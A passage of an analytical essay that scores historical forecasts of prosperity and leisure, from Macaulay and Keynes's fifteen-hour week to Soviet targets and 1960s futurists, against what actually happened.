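By 1930 Macaulay's prediction could be checked, and the world was in a slump. Conversable Economist points out that Macaulay had made essentially the same claim about long-run growth that John Maynard Keynes was making that year. In November 1930 the Harriman National Bank of New York reprinted the passage as a full-page newspaper advertisement, and an advertising agency then circulated it more widely.

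The Chatham Record, a newspaper in a small North Carolina town, gave Macaulay's prediction a whole page in *Cheer up! Our best times are still ahead of us!* (1930). *Cheer from Macaulay* (1930), a despatch from New York that the New Zealand Herald printed in January 1931, said the prediction fit the slump with extraordinary accuracy. The Hokitika Guardian, also in New Zealand, ran it twice in six weeks, first as *A Century Old Prophecy* and then as *History's Lesson*, which said that events had confirmed "a remarkable number of details". None of these articles mentioned that Macaulay had failed to predict the cars their readers were driving.

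According to the Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune's *Macaulay 105 Years Ago* (1937), the British MP Sir Arnold Wilson quoted Macaulay's prophecy against gloomy speakers in the House of Commons. His version kept the fifty million people, the undiscovered machines and the railways, but left out Sussex, the mountain tops and the prediction about the debt. Wilson concluded that Britons had as much reason for confidence as Macaulay had in 1830, but war broke out in 1939, and he died in it as an air gunner.

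The bank failed to reopen after the national bank closure of March 1933, and police arrested its former president, Joseph Harriman, on a charge of falsifying its books, according to TIME's *Bird, Ox, Horse, Lobster, Shark*. A jury later found him guilty of ordering $1,713,000 worth of false entries, TIME reported. Americans' best times were indeed still ahead of them in 1930, but that did not help people who needed the bank to be open in 1933.

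### Etzler, Mill and Bellamy

Other optimists of the century expected prosperity sooner. John Adolphus Etzler, a German engineer who had emigrated to Pennsylvania, published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men* in 1833. He promised to show how to create, "within ten years", a paradise where everyone would have more than they could want without labour or payment. Machines powered by wind, waves and sunlight would level mountains, drain swamps and build palaces for ordinary people.

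The ten years ran out in 1843, and that November Henry David Thoreau reviewed the book in *Paradise (To Be) Regained*. He enjoyed its ambition but objected that Etzler aimed only at comfort and pleasure, when people needed to reform themselves before they reformed nature. He also argued that most things would still take ordinary hard work.

Etzler was right that wind and sunlight carry far more energy than people use, but he lacked equipment that could use it to plough fields at a price people could afford. His ploughing machine, the Satellite, failed at a trial in England in the 1840s, and a colony his followers founded in Venezuela soon collapsed, with several deaths. By 2024, wind and solar power supplied about 15% of the world's electricity.

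John Stuart Mill wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that it was questionable whether all the mechanical inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He thought they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery and some manufacturers to make fortunes. The long stagnation that Allen describes was just ending, so Mill's doubt was reasonable as a description of the previous seventy years, but it would have been a poor forecast. Textile workers had a sixty-hour week in 1850, and by 1920 most British industrial workers worked about 48 hours a week, for much higher pay.

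Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) was a huge bestseller. Its hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation has become the only employer. Everyone receives the same yearly income, spends it with a card and retires at 45. Telephone lines carry live music into every home at any hour, and the hero remarks that his own generation would have called this "the limit of human felicity". Bellamy thought this plenty would come less from new machines than from ending the waste of competition.

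Americans in 2000 had the music at home and the credit cards that Bellamy predicted, though their cards drew on borrowed money. Average income had grown about 2% a year since 1887, to roughly nine times its earlier level, easily enough for the comforts he described. But the richest tenth received around two-fifths of pre-tax income, and most people worked into their sixties. Americans reached the prosperity he predicted without the institutions he thought it required, but they didn't distribute it as he expected.

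### What the accurate forecasts had in common

Macaulay's good predictions describe results, such as better food, richer counties and machines that nobody had yet invented, while his bad ones specify the means, such as steam engines or farms on mountains. Bellamy's predictions follow the same pattern. Predicting a result is safer because it can come about in more than one way. Suppose a society has five independent ways to become much richer, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but a forecaster who predicts that a particular one will work has only a 30% chance of being right.

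However, general predictions are easier to get right. Macaulay deserves only modest credit for predicting that people would be "better fed", because almost any positive rate of growth would have made that true. Condorcet's claim that progress has no limit can never be proved wrong, because it has no date. Macaulay's prediction of fifty million people was riskier, and it came true partly by luck.

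The successful forecasts also required little growth in any single year. Growth of 1% is barely noticeable from one year to the next, and over a century it can survive a famine, a world war and several financial crashes. Etzler allowed only ten years. Even an eightfold rise in income, which is far short of palaces for all, would have required growth of 23% a year, and one bad harvest or failed machine would have put him too far behind to catch up. A long horizon doesn't guarantee success, though. Malthus allowed a century, wrote in general terms and had historical evidence to support him, but he was wrong because the process he described stopped working.

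Altman's sentence about the next hundred years resembles Macaulay's forecast, while his hopes for the next couple of decades are closer to Etzler's. The comparison with Etzler is unfair in one respect, since Altman's company already sells working machines. But a working principle was not enough to bring the nineteenth century's inventions into homes quickly. A hundred years passed between Faraday's experiment and the wiring of a third of British houses for electricity.

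## Keynes and the other forecasters of the 1930s

A month before the Harriman bank advertised Macaulay's prophecy, Keynes published his own forecast, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, in two October 1930 issues of a London weekly, the *Nation & Athenaeum*. He had been giving versions of the essay as a talk since 1928, before the slump, and he kept its optimism when he revised it in 1930. The forecast is for 2030, so we can already judge most of it.

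Recent figures supported the pessimists of 1930. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) reproduces a series in which British income per person grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1881 and 1931, and by just 2% in total between 1911 and 1931. At the 1881–1931 rate, incomes would have risen by about 70% over the next hundred years, but Keynes expected them to rise by at least 300%.

### Compound interest and the eightfold rise

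Keynes thought that ordinary life in the civilised parts of the world had hardly improved in the four thousand years before 1700, and that no period had been more than twice as good as another. He blamed a shortage of important inventions and the failure of capital to accumulate. He illustrated the power of accumulation with the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth I invested about £40,000 of her share. Keynes calculated that at 3¼% a year this sum would have grown to about £4 billion by 1930, the estimated value of all Britain's foreign investments.

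Keynes's arithmetic is slightly wrong. At 3.25% a year, £40,000 grows to about £2.9 billion in 350 years, and reaching £4 billion takes a rate of 3.34%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the annual rate changes the result by more than £1 billion, which is a good reason for anyone forecasting that far ahead to give a range.

Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries", meaning Europe and North America, would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. A fourfold rise requires growth of about 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1%.

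He supported this with rough figures of 2% a year for capital growth and more than 1% a year for improvements in technical efficiency. He didn't explain how he combined them, but a modern calculation gives a result within his range. Economists often assume that 1% more capital per person adds about 0.3% to output per person. With a constant population, 2% growth in capital would then add 0.6 points to the 1% from better techniques. Output per person would grow 1.6% a year, or nearly fivefold in a century.

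Keynes quoted a 40% rise in output per head in American factories between 1919 and 1925, but he did not extrapolate from it to make a more dramatic forecast. The rise was about 5.8% a year, and a century at that pace would multiply output per head about 270 times.

### The fifteen-hour week

The second half of the essay is about what people would do with the money. Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we satisfy only by rising above our neighbours. He granted that relative needs may have no limit, but he thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and then turn to other things. He concluded that humanity might solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population".

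This prospect worried him. People had evolved to struggle for a living, and he feared something like a general nervous breakdown when they no longer had to. He thought the rich of his day had mostly failed at leisure. He therefore expected people to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because three hours a day would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*, from The Roots of Progress, points out that this was an estimate of how much work people would want, and that he implied production would need even less.

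Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, doubts that Keynes meant a fifteen-hour week to be the norm by 2030. Keynes described a gradual change, with "larger and larger classes and groups of people" escaping from want, and said avarice would remain useful for at least another century. This is a good reason not to treat fifteen hours as a precise forecast. But Keynes introduced the figure while imagining life a hundred years ahead, when everyone would be eight times better off, so it seems reasonable to compare it with the hours people work now.

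### Incomes rose as he predicted

By 2011, British income per person was 5.15 times its 1931 level, Crafts reports. That is growth of about 2.1% a year, and it put income above the bottom of Keynes's range with nearly twenty years of his forecast left. Starting from a slump year raises the multiple, but the result doesn't depend on it, because income also rose 5.3-fold from 1911 to 2011. American income per person in 2022 was 7.3 times its 1930 level, according to Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*, and would reach 7.9 times by 2030 with growth of only 1% a year. Measured from 1929, before the slump, the 2022 multiple is closer to 6.6.

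Keynes correctly forecast that Britain's growth would accelerate. It rose from about 0.5% a year in the fifty years before his essay to about 2% in the eighty years after it. Forecasters who expect rapid growth from AI can fairly cite him as proof that a long period of slow growth need not continue. But he predicted that Britain would grow about as fast as the United States already had, and no country has yet grown for decades at the rates in the boldest AI forecasts.

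*Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a book edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga, collects sixteen economists' judgements of Keynes's essay. One of them, Fabrizio Zilibotti, extended the test to most of the world. Using data from up to 127 countries, weighted by population, he found average growth of 2.9% a year between 1950 and 2000. That rate produces a fourfold rise in fifty years and would produce a 17-fold rise over a century.

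Zilibotti's average weights each country's growth rate by its population, so it measures how fast income grew in the country where a typical person lived, which in the later decades often meant China or India. Total income can grow at a different rate. Suppose two countries have equal populations. One has an income of 1 per person and grows at 5%, while the other has an income of 10 and grows at 2%. Zilibotti's method gives 3.5%, but their combined income grows by only 2.3%. Keynes's forecast also did well against income per person for the world as a whole, which grew by about 2.1% a year in Maddison's series over almost the same period.

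Some regions missed out. In 2000 average income in sub-Saharan Africa was $1,576, about 6% of the average in rich countries, and Zilibotti calculated that it would take a century of 3% growth to reach the rich countries' 2000 level. Keynes left most of the world out of his forecast and said little about how people even in the rich countries would share the gains. The economist Robert Solow calls this lack of interest in distribution "a serious flaw". He adds that if machines can easily replace workers, profits will take a growing share of income. In the extreme case, where robots make nearly everything, people could live only if they owned some of the capital, so he suggests spreading its ownership more widely.

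### The conditions failed and the forecast held

Neither of Keynes's two conditions held. The Second World War began nine years after his essay and killed more than 60 million people. The world's population has grown from about 2 billion to more than 8 billion, and America's has nearly tripled.

Keynes made his prediction that scarcity would end conditional on there being no major wars or large increase in population. He didn't attach those conditions to his prediction of a fourfold to eightfold rise in living standards, but he did list population control and the avoidance of war among four things that would govern "the pace at which we can reach our destination". Both a major war and rapid population growth followed, so if he was right about their effects, growth should have been slower than he expected.

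Keynes's range was wide enough for his forecast to come true despite many years of lost growth. A country that grows at 2.1% a year for a century ends up eight times richer. If war wipes out ten of those years of growth, it ends up about 6.5 times richer, and it would have to lose 33 years to end up only four times richer, the bottom of the range. The war did hurt living standards at the time. British output per person was 38% higher in 1941 than in 1931, but much of it was weapons, and consumption per person was 4% lower. By 1951 consumption per person was 19% above its 1931 level.

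Other forces made up for the damage. Technology improved faster than the 1% a year that Keynes considered safe to assume, and Europe grew unusually fast while it rebuilt. Keynes had worried about rapid population growth, but some economists came to fear the opposite. In 1938 Alvin Hansen, the president of the American Economic Association, warned that slow population growth might leave the United States stagnant, but a baby boom and decades of economic growth followed.

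Keynes deserves more credit for his figure than for his account of what it depended on. He made his forecast conditional on peace, but the figure proved correct despite a world war, so its accuracy is weak evidence for his reasoning.

### Hours fell by half as much as he expected

Keynes's fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. The average British worker worked 2,417 hours in 1931 and 1,641 in 2011, a fall of almost a third, but reaching Keynes's figure required a fall of two-thirds. The decline had also nearly stopped. Hours fell by less than 5% in the last twenty years of that period, and at that pace it would take more than two centuries to reach 780. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), average yearly hours in the countries the OECD covers ranged from about 1,330 to more than 2,200 in 2024.

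Average working hours are closer to Keynes's fifteen a week if we count everyone of working age, including students and others without jobs. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) gives an average of 19.6 hours of paid work a week for Britain on this basis. The study also points out that the British live partly on the labour of people abroad, who make many of the goods they buy.

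Keynes had some reason to expect a steep fall in working hours. In the thirty years before 1931, annual hours in Britain fell from 2,950 to 2,417. If they had kept falling by the same number of hours each year, the working week would have been about 12 hours a century later. If they had kept falling by the same percentage, it would have been about 24, so even the figures from his own period didn't support a single clear forecast. Nearly all of the drop came between 1911 and 1921, when the 48-hour week became standard in British industry. People who had just lived through this one-time change could easily mistake it for a trend. Keynes ignored the previous ten or twenty years when forecasting incomes, and he should have done the same for hours.

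There was also a trade-off between his two forecasts, because people who work less produce less. The income forecast came true by 2011 partly because the British were still working more than fifteen hours a week. If they had worked only fifteen, or 780 hours a year, with the same output per hour, their average income would have been roughly what it was in 1971, about 2.4 times the 1931 level instead of 5.15 times.

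### Counting a whole lifetime

Crafts argues that the usual comparison leaves out retirement. He calculates how much time a 20-year-old man could expect to have over the rest of his life for leisure and unpaid work, such as housework. After eight hours of sleep a day, a year contains 5,844 waking hours. If the man expects to live e more years, spend r of them in retirement and work h hours in each of the others, his free time is

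5,844 × e − (e − r) × h.

To estimate r, Crafts takes the life expectancy at each possible retirement age and weights it by the chance that the man lives to that age, is still in the workforce and then retires. In 1931 r was 4.66 years, so free time was 5,844 × 47.1 − 42.44 × 2,417, or about 172,700 hours. By 2011 free time had risen by 60%.

Keynes did not forecast working hours over a lifetime, so Crafts constructs a forecast from what an informed person of the 1930s might have assumed. In 1935 the demographer Enid Charles predicted that death rates below the age of 70 would fall for thirty years and then level off, while those above 70 would not improve. Her prediction for the 1960s was very close to the actual British death rates of 1961, so Crafts uses the 1961 rates for 2030. He also assumes that people work 780 hours a year and retire at 65, the usual pension age, or at 60, as civil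 servants could.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes, retiring at 65 | Keynes, retiring at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left at age 20 | 47.1 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Years in retirement | 4.7 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Working hours a year | 2,417 | 1,641 | 780 | 780 |
| Rise in free time since 1931 | | 60% | 51% | 53% |
| Rise if retirement counts half | | 44% | 51% | 44% |
| Share of waking life at work | 37% | 20% | 11% | 10% |

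By this measure, men have gained more free time than Keynes would have predicted. But about two-thirds of the gain comes in retirement, and free time before retirement rose by only 24%. The historian Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward, a philosopher, object that it is wrong to concentrate so much leisure in the last years of life, when people may be less able to enjoy it. If an hour of retirement counts half as much as an earlier hour, the actual gain falls short of the forecast that assumes retirement at 65 and roughly equals the other forecast. The gain exceeds the retirement-at-65 forecast only if a retired hour is worth at least 70% of an earlier one. Crafts thinks retirement deserves a high value because British people aged 65 to 70 report being more satisfied with their lives than people of working age.

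The last row of the table, however, shows that men in 2011 could expect to spend 20% of their waking lives at work, almost twice the share in Crafts's version of the forecast. Zilibotti's similar calculation in *Revisiting Keynes* also found that people worked about twice as large a share of their lives as Keynes would have expected. Crafts and Zilibotti mostly agree on the facts. Men in 2011 had more free time than the forecast implied because they could expect to live nine years longer, not because they had stopped working sooner or more completely. Whether Keynes was too optimistic about leisure depends on whether we count those extra years as leisure gained.

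Crafts's figures also cover only men. A couple in 1931 in which only the husband had a job did about 46 hours of paid work a week, while a couple in 2011 who both worked average hours did about 63. Some of the extra paid work replaced housework, which in married American households fell from about 40 hours a week in 1930 to 25 in 2001, according to figures Zilibotti cites from two different studies. For many households, though, who does paid work has changed more since 1930 than how much of it they do.

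### Why people kept working

Most explanations of why people have less leisure than Keynes predicted start with wages. A higher wage makes people richer, so they can afford more time off (the income effect), but it also raises the pay they give up for each hour off (the substitution effect). Richard Freeman, in a passage that Econlib quotes, writes that Keynes did not expect the substitution effect to be as strong as the income effect.

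A standard textbook model shows how the two can cancel out. Someone with T waking hours a week, an hourly wage w and unearned income N chooses to work

h = aT − (1 − a) × N ÷ w

hours, where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much that person values goods relative to leisure. Let a be 0.4 and T be 112. With no unearned income, the person works about 45 hours a week however high the wage is. A person whose investments bring in as much each week as 50 hours of work would choose to work about 15.

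Gary Becker and Luis Rayo think Keynes went wrong by looking at English gentlemen, who lived largely on land and investments. Extra wealth let these men take more leisure without increasing the pay they gave up by not working. Most people who have become rich since then did so through higher pay. Becker and Rayo mention reports that citizens of some Gulf states, who live mainly on oil revenue, work three or four hours a day. If their explanation is right, widespread income from capital is more likely than high wages to lead to a fifteen-hour week.

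Others argue that washing machines, television and air conditioning gave people new reasons to earn, and that medical care keeps improving in ways that cost money. Robert Frank adds that Keynes set aside relative needs too quickly. He says everyone wants quality and judges it against what other people have, even though few set out to outdo their neighbours. The standard for what counts as good therefore rises with average incomes.

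A 2012 essay published by Project Syndicate blames inequality for working hours not falling as far as Keynes predicted. It notes that hours stopped falling in the early 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that, so most people were not four or five times richer than in 1930. The timing fits British data, where each 10% rise in income came with a fall in hours of about 3% between 1931 and 1981, but only about 1% between 1981 and 2011. For the working week to shrink to fifteen hours by the time income had grown eightfold, hours would have had to fall by about 5% for each 10% rise in income.

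But Freeman says that in the United States the best-paid came to work the longest hours in the second half of the twentieth century, when "the workaholic rich replaced the idle rich". This is evidence against low pay being the main reason for long hours. It fits the substitution effect better, as well as Freeman's other suggestion, that many people like their jobs. Work has become more pleasant on average. The Roots of Progress cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimate that 47% of American jobs in 1910 were "disagreeable", such as farm labour and domestic service, compared with 3% in 2009.

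Crafts suggests that longer retirement, which makes up most of the gain in free time, may have kept the working week from shrinking further, an explanation earlier writers had overlooked. A man who reached 65 in 1931 could expect to live another 11.4 years, while a man who reached 65 in 2011 could expect another 18.3. To support the same yearly spending, the second man needed about 1.6 times as much in savings, which he had to earn while he was still working.

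None of these explanations makes long hours inevitable. In the mid-1970s the British, French and Germans worked slightly more than Americans did, but by about 2000 they worked only 70% to 75% as much. French output per hour rose by 83% between 1970 and 2000, compared with 38% in the United States, yet American income per person grew faster because the French took much of their gain as time off. Economists disagree about whether Europe's higher taxes or its preferences explain this. Rich countries with similar technology chose different working hours, so a forecaster who knew only the technology could not have predicted the hours in either Europe or the United States.

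### The technocrats and Stuart Chase's collection

Keynes was cautious by the standards of his day. In *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), the American economist Stuart Chase collected bolder estimates, which The Roots of Progress quotes at length. The most extravagant came from the technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy.

| Source of the estimate | Living standard | Working time |
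|---|---|---|
| The technocrats | $20,000 a year for every family | 16 hours a week |
| Charles Steinmetz, electrical engineer | "Necessities and comforts" | 2 hours a day |
| Harold Rugg, educator | A minimum 10 to 20 times that of 1929 | 16 to 20 hours a week |
| Fred Henderson, writer on power production | Ten times current output | Probably about 6 months a year |
| Walter Polakov, engineer | Not given | 24 hours a week, with 2 weeks off |
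| Buckminster Fuller, inventor | Basic necessities for all Americans | One 7-hour day a week for 4 million people |

Steinmetz, who died in 1923, had such hopes before the slump, and *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* traces similar ideas back to 1883. In 1912 the Austrian writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus proposed that everyone should work 35 hours a week for twelve years to supply the population's basic needs. That averages about nine hours a week over a 45-year working life.

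The technocrats' $20,000 would be about $400,000 in today's money, and the typical American family now earns roughly a quarter of that. In 1929, before the slump, total American output was about $3,400 for every four people, so an income of $20,000 for each family of four would have required almost six times as much output per person. Producing that much in about a third of the working time would have required output per hour to be some 17 times higher. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calculates that output per hour had risen about sixfold by 2007.

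It may be unfair to judge these figures as predictions. The Roots of Progress suggests that many of them were statements about what industry could produce if someone organised it properly. Henderson said his tenfold rise required no new inventions, but it depended on people having enough money to buy the goods. Chase was arguing against waste under capitalism, and thought that an "Industrial General Staff" appointed by the president could double the standard of living.

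The war provided a rough test of these claims about capacity. With the government buying everything that factories could make, American output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944. Chase's estimate that output could double therefore looks plausible for a depressed economy, although Americans achieved the increase by working longer hours, and much of it went to weapons. The tenfold estimates were far too high. Fuller calculated that modern man was 630 times "more able" than Adam, but weak links of the kind Jones describes held back total output, as they later did with computing.

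These estimates were also hard to disprove because they described what "could" happen, and their supporters could always blame politicians for not trying. Altman's line that everyone's lives "can be better" is hard to disprove for the same reason.

### Lord Birkenhead's 2030

In 1930 Lord Birkenhead, a former British Lord Chancellor, published *The World in 2030 A.D.*, a book of predictions for the same year that Keynes chose. He wrote that a child of 2030 would find 1930 as "primitive and quaint" as the children of his day found 1830. Altman's comparison with the lamplighter is nearly the same. Birkenhead died that September, less than two weeks before Keynes's essay appeared.

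Birkenhead expected high wages, low prices and a factory week of 16 or perhaps 24 hours, but he gave no income figure. Elsewhere in the book he wrote of a maximum week of ten hours, and of one week's work a month that would keep a family "in superb comfort". These figures are inconsistent, so he probably hadn't calculated them. Like Keynes, he worried about idleness, and he thought three straight weeks of football matches, cinema and crosswords would bore anyone without a good education.

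He expected this plenty to come from cheap power. He wrote that the atoms in a pound of water held ten million horsepower-hours of energy and that scientists would learn to release it before 2030. That figure is about right for fusing the hydrogen in the water into helium, but no power station yet runs on fusion. Today's nuclear plants split uranium, and they supply about a tenth of the world's electricity at a price that is far from negligible. He also predicted that coal would be "a fuel of the past". Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but the world burned a record amount of coal that year.

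Birkenhead was most accurate about television, predicting that people at home would see and hear distant events in full colour. He expected factories to grow steak from a piece of living tissue. In 2020 Singapore approved the sale of chicken grown this way, but it remains a novelty, and farming has not declined as he expected. He also predicted that private aeroplanes would replace cars and that injections would keep people young until they were 150, but neither has happened. He considered the end of epidemics "fairly certain", but Covid-19 became a pandemic in 2020.

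Keynes's worst forecast was that the next war would probably be more humane than the last, and that no country would bomb an enemy's industrial cities because the economic damage would ruin the attacker too. He knew that people had made a similar argument before 1914 and been wrong. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941.

Birkenhead reasonably assumed that science would keep advancing at about the pace of his own time, and he allowed that some inventions might arrive late. He wrote that an applied science can advance quickly for a few years and then stall, as the steam locomotive had since the 1860s. He could not have known in 1930 that television would keep improving while fusion power and rejuvenation would not arrive.

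## Forecasts of plenty and of scarcity, 1945 to 2000

Many forecasters after the Second World War named a quantity, a date or both, so we can score them more strictly than Macaulay or Birkenhead. Some expected plenty within a generation, and others expected mass starvation.

### Too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that "our children" would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", the phrase Altman later borrowed. He also expected them to know of great regional famines only from history and to live far longer than their parents.

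Strauss didn't say what would generate this electricity. Defenders of nuclear power have argued that he meant fusion rather than fission, the splitting of atoms that existing plants rely on. The Commission's fusion research was still secret, so he could not have named it. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no support for this defence in Strauss's papers, and the speech was about fission. When radio interviewers asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, he said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

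Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only a fifth, because the customer still pays for the power station and the wires.

Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap, but reactors were expensive to build. The US Department of Energy found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times what the utilities had estimated, even before interest. The newest American reactors, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion.

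Electricity became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. American households paid about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1954, or roughly 30 cents in 2024 money, and about 16.5 cents in 2024. But nearly all of that fall came before 1970, when nuclear reactors supplied little more than 1% of the country's electricity.

### Communism by 1980

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to build communism "in the main" within twenty years. It said the country would overtake the United States in output per person by 1970, and every family would have its own rent-free flat by 1980. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told the congress that real income per person would rise more than 3.5-fold over the twenty years, which requires growth of about 6.5% a year. That total rise is close to the low end of what Keynes had predicted for a whole century.

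*Building communism by numbers* (Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger) describes how about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on the text at a sanatorium outside Moscow. The detailed planning documents behind it projected that fruit consumption would rise from 10 kg per person in 1958 to 106 kg in 1980. Khrushchev dictated 46 pages of revisions. He warned against promises the party could not keep, but insisted on promising to overtake America by 1970.

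Khrushchev also gave the congress output targets, which we can compare with the Soviet Union's own later statistics.

| | 1960 | Target for 1980 | Actual 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 65 | 250 | 148 |
| Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 292 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 |
| Oil (million tonnes) | 148 | 690–710 | 603 |
| Coal (million tonnes) | 513 | 1,180–1,200 | 716 |
| Leather footwear (million pairs) | 419 | 900–1,000 | 743 |

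These are large increases, and by 1980 the Soviet Union made more steel than the United States. It did much worse with food and leisure. Farm output was supposed to rise 3.5-fold but rose by 50%, according to Frankland's 1983 report from Moscow, *Communism's many broken promises embarrass Andropov*. The average working week was about 40 hours, though the programme had promised 35 by 1970. In Maddison's series, Soviet income per person grew about 1.6-fold between 1960 and 1980 and stayed at roughly 35% of the American level. Some other estimates put it closer to half.

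American intelligence analysts had no wish to flatter Khrushchev, but they accepted much the same extrapolation for industry. In the CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961), written within a week of the speech, they thought the industrial target looked feasible because growth of 9% to 10% a year was in line with recent results. They calculated that Soviet industry, then about 42% of the size of America's, would be roughly as large by 1980 if it met the target and American industry grew by 4.5% a year. They correctly judged that Soviet farms would almost certainly miss their target.

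*Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms* (Vinokurov and Guryanov, 2025) dates the Soviet slowdown to 1963, while many economic historians date it to the 1970s. The paper compares the Soviet Union with a weighted mix of other economies and finds that Soviet GDP per person fell persistently below trend from that year, by about 12% on its preferred estimate. According to Frankland, growth slowed because it had depended on unused land, labour and cheap raw materials, and the country had run out of them.

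Khrushchev lost power in 1964. *New Five Year Plan Rejection of Khrushchev's Over-Ambitious Targets*, a 1966 newspaper report, says his successors planned for real incomes to grow by 30% by 1970, which would still leave the country behind the United States. But the party kept printing the old programme. Fokin and colleagues point out that the programme had no mechanism for revising its numbers, so the leadership could not easily change them without admitting failure. In 1983 the new leader, Yuri Andropov, conceded that parts of it showed "detachment from reality".

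### The Triple Revolution

Some Americans thought abundance had already arrived and worried about who would receive it. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation". Cybernation was the committee's term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it said would produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). Since most people could buy things only because they had jobs, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

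The committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and it expected faster growth. It also noted that unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. The committee predicted that if automation also spread through services, as many experts expected, there would be "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years.

Unemployment had fallen to about 5% by August 1964 and 3.8% by February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Private employers had about 49 million workers on their payrolls in 1964 and about 111 million in 2000.

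The committee calculated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment rising, plus a one-time $40–60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Over three years, that makes $130–150 billion. The committee thought finding so much extra demand would get harder every year, but output grew by about $176 billion between 1963 and 1966, before adjusting for inflation. Howard Bowen, chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, credited tax cuts and other fiscal policies for the fall in unemployment in the introduction to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). He expected the Vietnam War to reduce unemployment further.

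Bowen opposed slowing technology down, but he agreed with the committee about its pace. He wrote that productivity, which had grown about 3% a year since 1947, might keep growing at that rate or even faster. Both the optimists and the pessimists about jobs expected a productivity boom that didn't come.

The committee was partly right about black unemployment. It noted that the black rate was more than twice the white rate, and the ratio was still about two to one in 2000. It also said that the black rate would not drop substantially, but by 1969 the rate for non-white workers was about two-fifths below its 1963 level.

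### The year 2000, seen from 1967

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. People remember it mostly for a list of a hundred likely inventions, but it also contains income projections for many countries. Kahn and Wiener called these "surprise-free", meaning that they assumed existing trends would broadly continue. A shorter version, subtitled "A Framework for Speculation", appeared the same year in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*.

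| Change in income per person, 1965–2000 | Kahn and Wiener's projection | Actual (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9-fold rise | 2.2-fold rise |
| Japan | 10-fold rise | 3.5-fold rise |
| Soviet Union (later its successor states) | 3.6-fold rise | Slight fall |
| China | 3.3-fold rise | 5-fold rise |

For the United States, they projected a rise from about $3,600 to about $10,200, in 1965 dollars. The actual figure for 2000 was about $7,700, roughly a quarter less. They had assumed growth of 3% a year, faster than the American average since 1950 but slower than the boom of the mid-1960s. Their larger errors also reflected conditions at the time. Japan was growing at close to 10% a year, and China had recently suffered the worst famine of the century.

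They also described a "leisure-oriented" society in which people would work about 1,100 hours a year, with a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday. This was more an illustration of what such wealth would allow than a firm forecast. American workers averaged about 1,830 hours in 2000, two-thirds more than in that society, yet American incomes still fell short of the projection.

Time's *The Futurists* (1966) went much further, estimating that by 2000 even American families in which nobody worked would have $30,000–$40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. That is about $160,000–$210,000 in 2000 dollars. The median family had about $51,000 in 2000. Time also expected only 10% of the population to be working, according to *What we got wrong*, the European Union Institute for Security Studies' review of failed forecasts. About 49% of Americans had jobs in 2000, up from the 40% that Time gave for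 1966.

### The slowdown after 1973

American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, and by about 1.5% a year from then until 1995. By 1995 it was 1.39 times its 1973 level. Had the old trend continued, it would have been 1.84 times that level, so the shortfall was 24%. Growth in American income per person slowed less, because the baby boomers reached working age and more women took paid jobs. Growth in income per person fell from about 4% to under 2% a year in western Europe, and from 8% to less than 3% in Japan.

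Forecasters in the 1960s had a better excuse than those who extrapolate from a few good years, since the boom had lasted a generation. But some of its causes were temporary. Europe and Japan were rebuilding and adopting American methods, and a country that grows by catching up must slow down as the gap closes. Catching up doesn't explain the American slowdown, and economists still argue about what does.

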